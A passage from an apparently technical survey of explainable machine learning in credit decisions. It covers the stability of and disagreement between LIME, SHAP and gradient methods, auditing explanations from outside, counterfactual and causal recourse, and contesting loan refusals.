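Another option is to remove the randomness. *ABLE* (Khadka, Shree and colleagues, 2025) describes DLIME, a version of LIME that selects nearby training cases by a fixed procedure instead of generating random ones. For SHAP, an analyst can replace a random background with a few cluster averages. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but the results could be far from those obtained with the full training data as background, and an error is harder to notice when every run repeats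 it.

Uncertainty intervals show the sampling error. Slack and colleagues proposed a Bayesian framework, including a version of LIME called BayesLIME, that gives each score a range of plausible values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note that its evaluation did not address changes in the ranking. An interval for sampling error also does not show how a score would change if the lender retrained the model. Intervals often overlap, and in Caraker and colleagues' simulations, a method that did not rank features with overlapping intervals could order only about 22 of 40 correlated pairs.

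Smoothing deals with sensitivity to the input. If the noise that SmoothGrad adds to its copies of the input has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average slope in the ripple example is

$$1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$$

With $\sigma = 0.003$, the slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11 instead of between −9 and 11. Fitting a straight line to the same noisy copies, as LIME does, gives the same slope on average.

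Smoothing also makes it possible to certify stability by proving a limit on how much the explanation can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves such a limit for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME. The limit on the Lipschitz ratio is proportional to the model's steepest gradient divided by $\sigma$, and does not grow with the number of features. A larger $\sigma$, meaning more noise, gives a stronger guarantee but makes the explanation less local. If a lender refuses everyone with a credit score below 650, heavy smoothing makes that cutoff affect the explanations for people whose scores are far from it.

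Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, LINEX, is designed to leave out features whose effect changes direction, so that one applicant isn't advised to raise their salary while a very similar applicant is advised to lower it. It fits linear models to several sets of variations at once and limits how large each model's weights can be. If a feature raises the output in one set and lowers it in another, its weights tend to cancel and the feature drops out. If the effect has the same direction in both sets, LINEX tends to keep the smaller effect. LINEX was much more stable than LIME and about as faithful. But if one set of variations in the ripple example gave a slope of 11 and another gave −9, LINEX would drop $x$, the only feature that affects the output.

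Khadka and colleagues changed where the samples come from. Their method, ABLE, starts from points near the input, nudges each one until the model's decision changes, and then nudges it back. This produces pairs of points on either side of the nearest decision boundary, and ABLE fits a linear model to them. In tests on 18 neural networks, ABLE was more faithful than LIME and three of LIME's successors on 16, the most stable on 12, and tied for the most stable on four. However, an ABLE explanation describes the boundary, which can be far from the applicant.

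None of these stability measures can show that an explanation is right. In the lender example, LIME with a very wide neighborhood gave every applicant the same explanation, so its Lipschitz ratio was zero. But for applicant (0,1), who already has low debt, that explanation assigns debt as much importance as the missing job.

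## Why do methods disagree, and can an outsider tell which is right?

Two methods can give different reasons for the same decision by the same model, even when both run without error. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

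Nearly all of them thought comparing raw scores was pointless, because LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares of the output are on different scales. They considered explanations to disagree when the top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy contributed to the denial and another in which it counted against it.

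### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations, $A$ and $B$, have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, the same sign, or both. Suppose two methods give these top four reasons for a refusal, where a minus sign means that the feature counted against the applicant:

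| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Savings (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Age (−) |
| 4 | Savings (−) | Job (−) |

The lists share income, age and savings, so feature agreement is 0.75. Income and age each have the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5. Income and savings each have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only income matches in both rank and sign, which gives a score of 0.25.

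The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients on records of criminal defendants, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. They used so many samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so sampling noise is not the main cause of the disagreements they found.

On the defendant and loan data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a feature agreement of 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had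 a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures are easy to misread. The defendant data has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Sign agreement can also be low when the methods don't conflict. For the lender's applicant (0,1), who has low debt but no stable job, the gradient for the job is +1 because getting a stable job would raise the output, while the SHAP value is −0.375 because lacking one lowered it. Both methods rank the job first, but their sign agreement on the top feature is zero.

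### How practitioners choose

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about defendants. When they saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for someone looking for faults in a model, because an explanation that reveals a fault is often the one that looks wrong.

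Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve conflicts. This figure covers only the 14 people who said they had met such conflicts in their work. Seven had personal rules, such as using whichever method was easiest to implement, and five had no answer. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

### One model, several approximations

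Two members of that research team soon argued that the conflicts follow from how the methods work. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods, including all six in the study, fit a linear function $g$ to the model $f$ around an input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ after that change. SmoothGrad adds noise to the features and matches slopes, and its result approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero scales the whole input down by a random factor and also matches slopes. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features off and match outputs, but they weight the resulting cases differently.

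These choices matter even for a linear model. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for each year in the current job and 1 point for each £1,000 of savings, and an applicant has one year and £10,000. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the job first. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give (3, 10), which ranks savings first. Both rankings are correct, but their rank agreement is zero. Han and colleagues showed that on any linear model, the methods that add noise agree with the gradient, and those that scale features or switch them off agree with gradient × input. Krishna and colleagues had found the same split between the gradient methods in their data.

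Koenen and Wright reproduced the conflict on the defendant data and attributed it mainly to differences in how the methods measure an effect, not in their quality. One such difference is the choice of baseline. If integrated gradients starts from an average applicant with five years in the job and £9,000 in savings, the applicant's job score changes from 3 to −12 and the savings score from 10 to 1, so the job now ranks first by magnitude. The new baseline lowers every applicant's job score by 15 and savings score by 9. Each feature's scores under the two baselines are therefore perfectly correlated across applicants, even though the features can swap ranks for any one applicant. Koenen and Wright found high correlations of this kind among the methods that don't rely on plain gradients.

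When the model is not linear, no linear explanation can be accurate everywhere. For the lender who requires both a stable job and low debt, any linear function of the two features is off by at least 0.25 for at least one of the four types of applicant. Han and colleagues proved a general version, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Given any explanation, they find an input where it does badly and construct a neighborhood that includes that input.

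Tests of faithfulness have the same limitation. Han and colleagues tested how well each method identified unimportant features for a neural network that predicted life expectancy. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the test replaced those features with zeros, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise to them. Anyone who uses a faithfulness test to choose between conflicting methods may therefore be determining the result by their choice of test.

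For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return a linear model's own weights, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad. Koenen and Wright say the ideal scores for a linear model are proportional to weight times value, and they consider plain gradients unsuitable for dividing up a prediction. The two groups disagree because they have different uses in mind. An applicant needs the 3 to work out what another year in the job would add, but explaining where the applicant's 13 points came from takes both the 3 and the 10.

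### When a conflict is informative

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for deciding whether a conflict between two methods is substantive. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or patches, and then compares their baselines and how they fill in missing features. Next, the analyst reruns each method with more computation to measure its approximation error. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if none of these factors accounts for the difference. By this standard, many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured are not substantive, because the methods used different definitions of importance.

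The protocol prevents false alarms, but Sarpong and Commey also claim that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model, which seems too strong. For the lender's applicant (0,0), who has neither a stable job nor low debt, the gradient is zero for both features and SHAP gives each −0.125. From the two results together, a developer can learn that both features count against the applicant and that a small improvement in only one would achieve nothing. *XALIGN* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model, and *GRANITE* (2026) describes a method that searches for regions of the data where explanations agree.

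All of this helps a developer who can run several methods and knows what each one measures. An applicant who is refused a loan usually receives only one explanation, from a method the lender chose.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. A developer debugging a model and a company building a diagnostic tool with doctors want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation the customer can't use to challenge the refusal.

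Their argument depends on how much the bank can choose. It picks the method, its settings, the model and often the reference data, and it may have several defensible options for each. For every person in the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of a single model's decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. An examiner can rule out a method that ignores the model, but often has no objective basis for calling one of two reasonable explanations more correct.

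Bordt and colleagues anticipated the objection that different methods measure different things, and answered that this was their point. If several questions are legitimate, the bank can choose which one to answer. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an examiner would gain much from checking the bank's explanations. Even to check whether the explanations match the model, the examiner must be able to submit hypothetical applicants and see the decisions. An examiner with that access can ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly for discrimination, using cases they choose. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out which legal questions such tests can settle.

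This is a strong argument about proving discrimination. It is weaker when applied to an applicant who wants to qualify next time, because a lender also profits from finding good borrowers and so has some reason to give useful advice.

### Auditing from the outside

Customers could instead pool the explanations they have received and look for inconsistencies. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many records this would take. The auditor in this analysis sees the features, decision and explanation for each of $n$ randomly drawn people, but cannot submit new cases or look inside the model.

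They treat each explanation as a region around the person plus a simple rule for predicting the model's decisions there. In the anchor for applicant (0,1), for example, the region is everyone without a stable job and the rule is "refuse". Half of all applicants are in that region, so about 50 of every 100 pooled records test the rule.

An explanation counts as bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share $\gamma$ of the people in its region, and the auditor tries to estimate what share of all explanations are bad. The difficulty depends on the *locality* $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one person in a million, a million records will include about one person from it on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg gave a procedure that succeeds with roughly

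$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

records, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the errors the auditor will tolerate. They also proved that no procedure can do much better in general. If the number of records is well below $1/\lambda$, then for any auditing procedure there is some model and set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

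Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the auditor has one test case per region and finds that the rules fail on 10% of these cases. Every rule might be wrong for 10% of its region, or half the rules might be perfect and the other half wrong for 20%. If $\gamma$ is 15%, none of the explanations are bad in the first situation and half are bad in the second, but the auditor's records look the same in both.

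The region a local explanation covers can become extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example where the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball around that point is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, the number in the German loan data, this upper limit is less than one person in a billion.

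The spheres are artificial, and the argument that real explanations cover such tiny regions is mostly informal. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit anchors when the data has few features. Their theorems don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't specify a region or a rule to compare with other people's decisions. Passing the audit also wouldn't establish trust, since an explanation can match the model nearby and still mislead in some other way.

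### When explanations do help an auditor

An auditor has much better prospects if they can choose the cases and the provider answers honestly. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studied an auditor who knows what type of model the provider uses and wants to know whether changing one particular feature alone could change a decision.

For a linear model, a single counterfactual is enough to reveal the relative weights. Suppose the lender with the points system approves anyone who scores at least 20, and its files also contain a numerical index for each postcode. The applicant with one year in the job and £10,000 of savings has 13 points. The nearest approved point, measured by straight-line distance with savings in thousands of pounds, is 3.1 years and £10,700. The changes of 2.1 and 0.7 are in the same 3-to-1 ratio as the weights. If the postcode index is the same at both points,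 its weight is zero and the model does not use it.

For decision trees, the explanation was the path of conditions that led to the decision. Auditing a tree of depth 15 trained on credit-default data took an average of 54 queries with explanations, compared with 905 when the auditor tested random pairs of cases. Anchors for linear models gave the auditor no extra information in the worst case, but more typical anchors more than halved the number of queries on census data.

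These savings depend on the provider's honesty. If the provider answers every query with a model other than the one it deploys, the auditor cannot detect the substitution. If the decisions are genuine but the anchors might be false, the auditor has to verify the anchors. Checking an anchor's claimed precision to within $\Delta$ requires a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, while testing random pairs without explanations can require only on the order of $1/\Delta$. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects dishonesty to ignore anchors, which agrees with Bordt and colleagues' conclusion.

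Cryptography can replace some of the missing trust. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank commits to a secret model in advance, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation. The proof lets a customer confirm that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, without revealing the model's weights. The customer also contributes to the random seed, so the bank can't pick a convenient one. For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. But the bank still chooses which model to commit to, and it can also choose LIME's neighborhood size unless someone else sets it.

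## Can an explanation tell a person what to change?

The lender approves only people who have both a stable job and low debt. For applicant (0,0), who has neither, SHAP gives each feature −0.125. Finding a stable job would not change the decision on its own, but the applicant might conclude from these values that it would solve half the problem.

A person can't learn this from the scores alone. Suppose another lender's model outputs a chance of approval, starting from zero and adding 0.25 for a stable job and 0.25 for low debt. Its average output is also 0.25, its output for (0,0) is also 0, and SHAP again gives each feature −0.125. With this lender, a stable job would help, so the same change has different effects even though the two explanations are identical. A theorem shows that, for flexible enough models, attributions of this kind can do no better than guessing what a change would do.

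### How often the stated reasons can change the decision

American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, companies typically pick the features with the highest scores from a method such as SHAP or LIME. The researchers proposed ranking features by a *responsiveness score* instead:

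$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\text{allowed changes to feature } j \text{ that lead to approval}}{\text{all allowed changes to feature } j}$$

Constraints determine which changes are allowed. For example, an applicant can't choose a new age, and a longer account history also makes the applicant older. In one example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1, while age scores 0.

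They tested logistic regression models on three public credit datasets and named up to four features for each refused applicant. The percentages below are shares of all refused applicants.

| Dataset | Could qualify by changing one feature | SHAP named such a feature | LIME named such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German loans | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
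| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations listed only features that could not change the decision on their own. Much of this was unavoidable, because 36.8% of refused applicants needed to change at least two features together and the model would have refused another 22.2% whatever they changed. But among the applicants whom a single change could help, SHAP explanations included a useful feature for just over half, and LIME explanations for fewer than one in five. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, reduced the SHAP figure only from 77.3% to 70.3%.

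Responsiveness scores can miss changes that work only in combination. For applicant (0,0), the job and the debt each score zero, although changing both would work. The score also counts easy and hard changes equally unless someone specifies how difficult each one is.

Even a responsive feature is of little use to a person who doesn't know how much to change it and in which direction. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. A boosted-tree model would have approved the application if that figure had been below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could qualify through a change in income only by earning at least 581 less.

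A list of the main reasons for a refusal can be useful even if the applicant cannot act on them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that official American guidance suggests finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average applicant, or with the average among those who scored at or just above the passing mark. This identifies the applicant's greatest weaknesses, which may be impossible to fix. An applicant whom a lender refused largely because of something they cannot change may want to know that, and advice limited to easy changes would hide it.

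### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual explanation gives the direction and size of a change. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that it requires no knowledge of what causes what, because it describes only the model. But a person who follows it has to act in the world, and Barocas and colleagues identified four assumptions behind the idea that acting on an explanation is straightforward.

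One assumption is that each change in a feature corresponds to an action. People can raise their income by changing jobs, waiting for a raise or working longer hours. If the model also counts time in the current job, an applicant who moves to a better-paid one may reach the recommended income and still be rejected. An applicant who waits for a raise also gains time in the job, and may qualify with less than the recommended income. The explanation might not mention time in the job, since it lists only what should change.

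Counterfactual methods also assume that the training data can put different features on a common scale. A year in the job might count as much as 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's data and 10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for that person to stay another year in the job or earn more.

A third assumption is that the loan can be considered apart from the rest of the applicant's life. Telling an applicant to stay in a job longer is poor advice if they need to leave it for better health insurance.

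The last assumption is that the model stays the same, that changing a feature in one direction always has the same kind of effect, and that the outcome is yes or no. A model might favor people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so an applicant can stay too long. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that get an applicant a loan at a high rate may differ from those needed for a low one. If nobody regulates which loan the explanation covers, the lender can explain how to get the most profitable one.

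*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which the counterfactuals that 20 online workers preferred matched the closest ones in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers then ran a two-day study of credit applications with 41 people and used the findings to model how people choose. The model predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. According to research cited in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, but a counterfactual that doesn't fit their needs may be worse than such a list.

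### When one change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, showed how advice can ask too much of people if it ignores the way features affect one another. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \ge 225{,}000$$

The applicant earns 75,000 dollars a year and has 25,000 in savings, which gives a score of 200,000. To qualify by changing one feature alone, the applicant needs a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000.

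Now suppose people in this position save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 0.3 dollars to savings and raises the score by $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$. A raise of 10,000 is enough, because it brings salary to 85,000 and savings to 28,000, for a score of $85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$.

Side effects can also work against the applicant. In an example from Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and the applicant is 0.5 short. If spending rises by $\alpha$ for every unit of extra income, the applicant needs a raise of

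$$\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

Someone who spends half of any raise needs a raise of 1 unit instead of 0.5. If spending rises as fast as income, no raise will be enough.

Karimi and colleagues proved that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if those features don't affect any others. Their alternative, causal recourse, searches for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest approved point, and uses a causal model to predict how that action would change other features. For 50 refused applicants in German loan data, following the counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than causal recourse when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old, the counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while causal recourse meant waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars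 less.

The researchers calculated these costs with a causal model that they assumed and then fitted with linear regressions. The comparison therefore shows how much correct causal knowledge could save, but not whether a lender could obtain that knowledge.

### What the lender would have to know

In some cases, neither ordinary data nor experiments can supply that knowledge. Plečko and colleagues describe two causal models in which a person can change $x$ from 0 to 1, and the lender approves if a second feature, $w$, is at least 1. An unobserved personal factor, $u$, follows a normal distribution around zero. When $x = 0$, both models set $w = u$. When $x = 1$, one sets $w = 1 + u$ and the other sets $w = 1 - u$.

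Because $u$ is as likely to be positive as negative, both models produce the same data, even in a randomized experiment. But they give different results for a refused person with $x = 0$ and $w = 0.5$, whose $u$ must be 0.5. In one model, changing $x$ to 1 raises $w$ to 1.5 and the person is approved, while in the other, $w$ stays at 0.5 and the person is refused again.

A person's circumstances can also change between attempts. A student who retakes an exam has much the same ability as before but may have slept better or worse. Records of the same people before and after they act would help with both problems, and Plečko and colleagues developed methods for learning from such records. Without them, the methods have to assume how the two attempts are related.

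Sometimes a lender doesn't know which feature is the cause and which is the effect. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings might reduce debt, or whose debt might prevent saving. The data fit both possibilities. The easiest action under either one fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works either way and takes slightly more effort.

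They tested two methods for finding such actions. The strict method recommends an action only if it appears to work under every causal graph that fits the data, where a graph records which features affect which. The looser method requires the action to work under only a chosen share of the graphs. In a simulation with a chain of 20 features, the strict method recommended an action to 341 of 1,000 refused people, and the action worked for 251 of them. The looser method, with the required share set at 80%, recommended an action to 436 people, but it worked for only 184.

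All 436 pieces of advice had passed the looser method's check. With 20 possible graphs, an action could pass the check even if it failed under four of them, and the true graph could be one of those four. A lender that counted only how many people received advice would prefer the looser method, even though it helped fewer of them.

The strict method did much better in a simulated loan problem with only four possible graphs. It gave advice to 93.7% of applicants when they could increase their savings directly, and on average 98.7% of the advice worked. It found advice for only 20.0% when they could not. Li and colleagues could count the true successes only because they had generated the data.

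### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

Advice can also change a model's prediction without improving the outcome it predicts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid. The model relies partly on symptoms, so a visitor who takes cough drops may get a more favorable prediction while being just as likely to be infected. Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the actual risk. Counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse both look for the easiest way to change the prediction, so they may recommend the cough drops.

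Improvement-focused recourse recommends only actions on the causes of the real outcome. It looks for the cheapest action after which the outcome will be good with at least a chosen probability $\gamma$. If the model's predictions remain accurate on average after people act, and the model accepts anyone whose predicted probability of a good outcome is above $t$, the chance of acceptance is at least

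$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, this guarantees acceptance with a probability of at least 0.9.

The researchers simulated three settings in which people could easily change the prediction without changing the real outcome. In all three, acting on counterfactuals or causal recourse almost never improved that outcome. When the model predicted programming skill, both methods recommended only that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, such as by making more commits (recorded changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes far more effort.

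Lenders have a strong reason to give advice that improves the outcome, because promising to accept people who have changed only the prediction would commit them to wrong decisions. Applicants have more mixed interests, since changing only the prediction may be an easier way to get what they want. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. Recourse in their sense also assumes that the original decision was correct, whereas a person who contests a decision starts from the possibility that it was wrong, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

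### When the lender retrains the model

Following advice can take months or years, and the lender may have a new model by then. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a legal promise. A person who made the recommended changes would get the loan whatever the new model predicted.

Without such a promise, even retraining on the same data can invalidate the advice. In the 2022 simulations, retrained models with similar accuracy were unlikely to accept people who had followed counterfactual or causal recourse advice, but retraining hardly affected people who had followed improvement-focused advice.

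The advice can also change the data the lender uses to train its next model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their GitHub activity. If it advises rejected applicants to make more commits, many may use tools that generate commits automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, so the next model gives it no weight and the applicants are rejected again.

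They proved that, if no hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The first is by telling people to change an *effect* of the outcome, such as GitHub activity when the outcome is skill. The second is when the decision or the advice depends on such an effect, even if people are told to change only causes.

Another of their examples shows how this second route can undermine advice that makes people better qualified. Half of applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified, compared with 45% of the rest. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are active. The company invites anyone more likely than not to be qualified, so it rejects only inactive people without a degree.

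If these people get degrees, about 18% of them become qualified, but their records now look the same as those of everyone else with a degree. Suppose there are 100 new training records, 20 of them from people who followed the advice. The other 80 include 40 people who already had a degree, of whom 22 are qualified. The 20 newcomers add fewer than four qualified people. About 26 of the 60 people with degrees are now qualified, or 43%, so the retrained model rejects all 60.

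In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactual or causal recourse advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice stayed the same in every setting tested. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the 80% drop is an example of how badly the advice can fail, not an estimate of how often it does. They recommend that organizations suggest only changes that can make the applicant better qualified.

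*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a method for choosing recommendations that accounts for how they affect later models. This method, too, assumes that the causal model is known.

Another remedy is to build in a safety margin. Recall the lender that gives 3 points for each year in the job and 1 point for each £1,000 of savings, and approves anyone with 20 points. An applicant with one year in the job and £10,000 has 13 points and could qualify by saving another £7,000. If retraining might lower each weight by up to 10%, the applicant needs savings $s$, in thousands of pounds, such that

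$$2.7 \times 1 + 0.9\,s \ge 20$$

This requires about £19,200 in total, so the applicant has to save another £9,200 instead of £7,000. If the model stays the same, the extra £2,200 was unnecessary.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) provides an algorithm that finds the least demanding advice with such a guarantee for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. For linear models, earlier methods either offered less protection or required substantially more effort from people for the same protection. The guarantee holds only if the new model stays within the limit chosen in advance. A model that drops a feature, as in the GitHub example, could easily exceed that limit.

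### Offering a choice

Lenders often don't know which changes a particular person would find easy. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several different counterfactuals so that people can choose. It is more reasonable to rely on applicants than on the lender to know how hard each change would be for them. But every option can still ignore the same side effects. Barocas and colleagues add that a long enough list would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. A lender could instead tailor its advice to an applicant's health, family and plans, but few people would want to give a lender that information.

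*Follow the Herd* (Madaan and Bedathur, 2026) uses the histories of past users to estimate how difficult changes are. It treats a sequence of changes as easy if many people have made it, then searches for a likely sequence that ends in the desired decision. In experiments, the method found easier actions than existing approaches did, without anyone specifying the difficulty of changes by hand. However, it assumes that changes common among past users are feasible for the current user. Someone without a secure job, for example, may be unable to get a raise that came easily to people with one.

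A person can also ask for help turning a counterfactual into practical steps. *Show Me How* (2025) tested counterfactual health advice with a conversational agent that answered follow-up questions. Twenty-eight participants (82.3%) completed a task that required them to justify the recommendations, taking two minutes on average. About 65% of informed users checked the recommendations against visual explanations, compared with 29% of novices. This is evidence that people can work with such advice, but following it for months is much harder.

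## Can an explanation help someone challenge a decision?

Unlike someone seeking recourse, a person who contests a loan refusal wants the lender to reverse it even though nothing about the person has changed. Researchers often say that decisions should be explained so that people can contest them, but few have worked out which explanations would give someone grounds for a reversal.

### What makes a refusal wrong

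Freiesleben and colleagues judge a lender by its own standards. If the lender wants to lend to everyone who would repay, then refusing someone who would have repaid is *normatively incorrect*. No lender can observe this in advance, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from features $x$, such as income, and approves those above a threshold $\tau$. A decision is *epistemically correct*, meaning correct given what the features can reveal, if it follows this rule with the true probability:

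$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{repays} \mid x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lender's actual decision can depart from the rule because its model only estimates the probability, and because its records may contain errors.

Suppose a lender's threshold for approval is an 80% chance of repayment, and 70% of applicants with a certain record would repay. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, even though 70% of the refusals are normatively incorrect. If 90% of them would repay and the model wrongly estimated 70%, the refusals would also be epistemically incorrect.

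Most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court, so an applicant benefits from an argument based on principles the lender already accepts. The definitions don't cover complaints that those principles are unjust or that the model discriminates, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left to research on fairness.

### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

An explanation might help a person contest a decision by exposing something that makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in German loan data, where a decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344. The nearest counterfactual changed only the amount, to 1,382, so the tree would have approved the same person for a slightly larger loan. LIME also gave the amount a positive weight.

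The applicant could argue that two requests this similar deserve the same decision. If so, the tree decided exactly one of them wrongly, but the mistake may have been approving 1,382. The lender could then fix the inconsistency by refusing both.

Two people can make the same complaint about a refusal when only one of them was wrongly refused. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, be an applicant's true chance of repayment, and suppose the threshold for approval is 0.5. A faulty model estimates this chance as $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and as $2 - 2x$ otherwise, so it approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2 and another at 0.8. Each can point to someone only about 0.05 away whom the model approves, but only the applicant at 0.8 should have been approved.

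LIME provides even weaker evidence because its slopes describe the estimated probability. At $x = 0.6$, the faulty model's slope is −2, while the true slope is 1. An applicant with this value could correctly object that the model treats a strength as a weakness. But the model rightly approves this applicant and everyone with a similar $x$, so the wrong slope has not led to a wrong decision.

An anchor for refusal can conflict with a rule that people consider a sufficient reason for approval, such as having large savings. If some people satisfy both, the model must be wrong about some of them. An applicant who satisfies a correct rule for approval can use it to prove that the refusal was wrong, but could have done so without seeing the anchor.

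All these arguments also rely on the person's intuition, which may be wrong. For example, a lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore conclude that such conflicts show only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant. Most models do, so this is not enough to overturn a decision. The German example can't be used to estimate how often real applicants would find such conflicts, because the researchers let the tree grow until it overfitted. The tree classified about 68% of test cases correctly, in a dataset where 70% of borrowers were good risks.

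### Evidence that would justify a reversal

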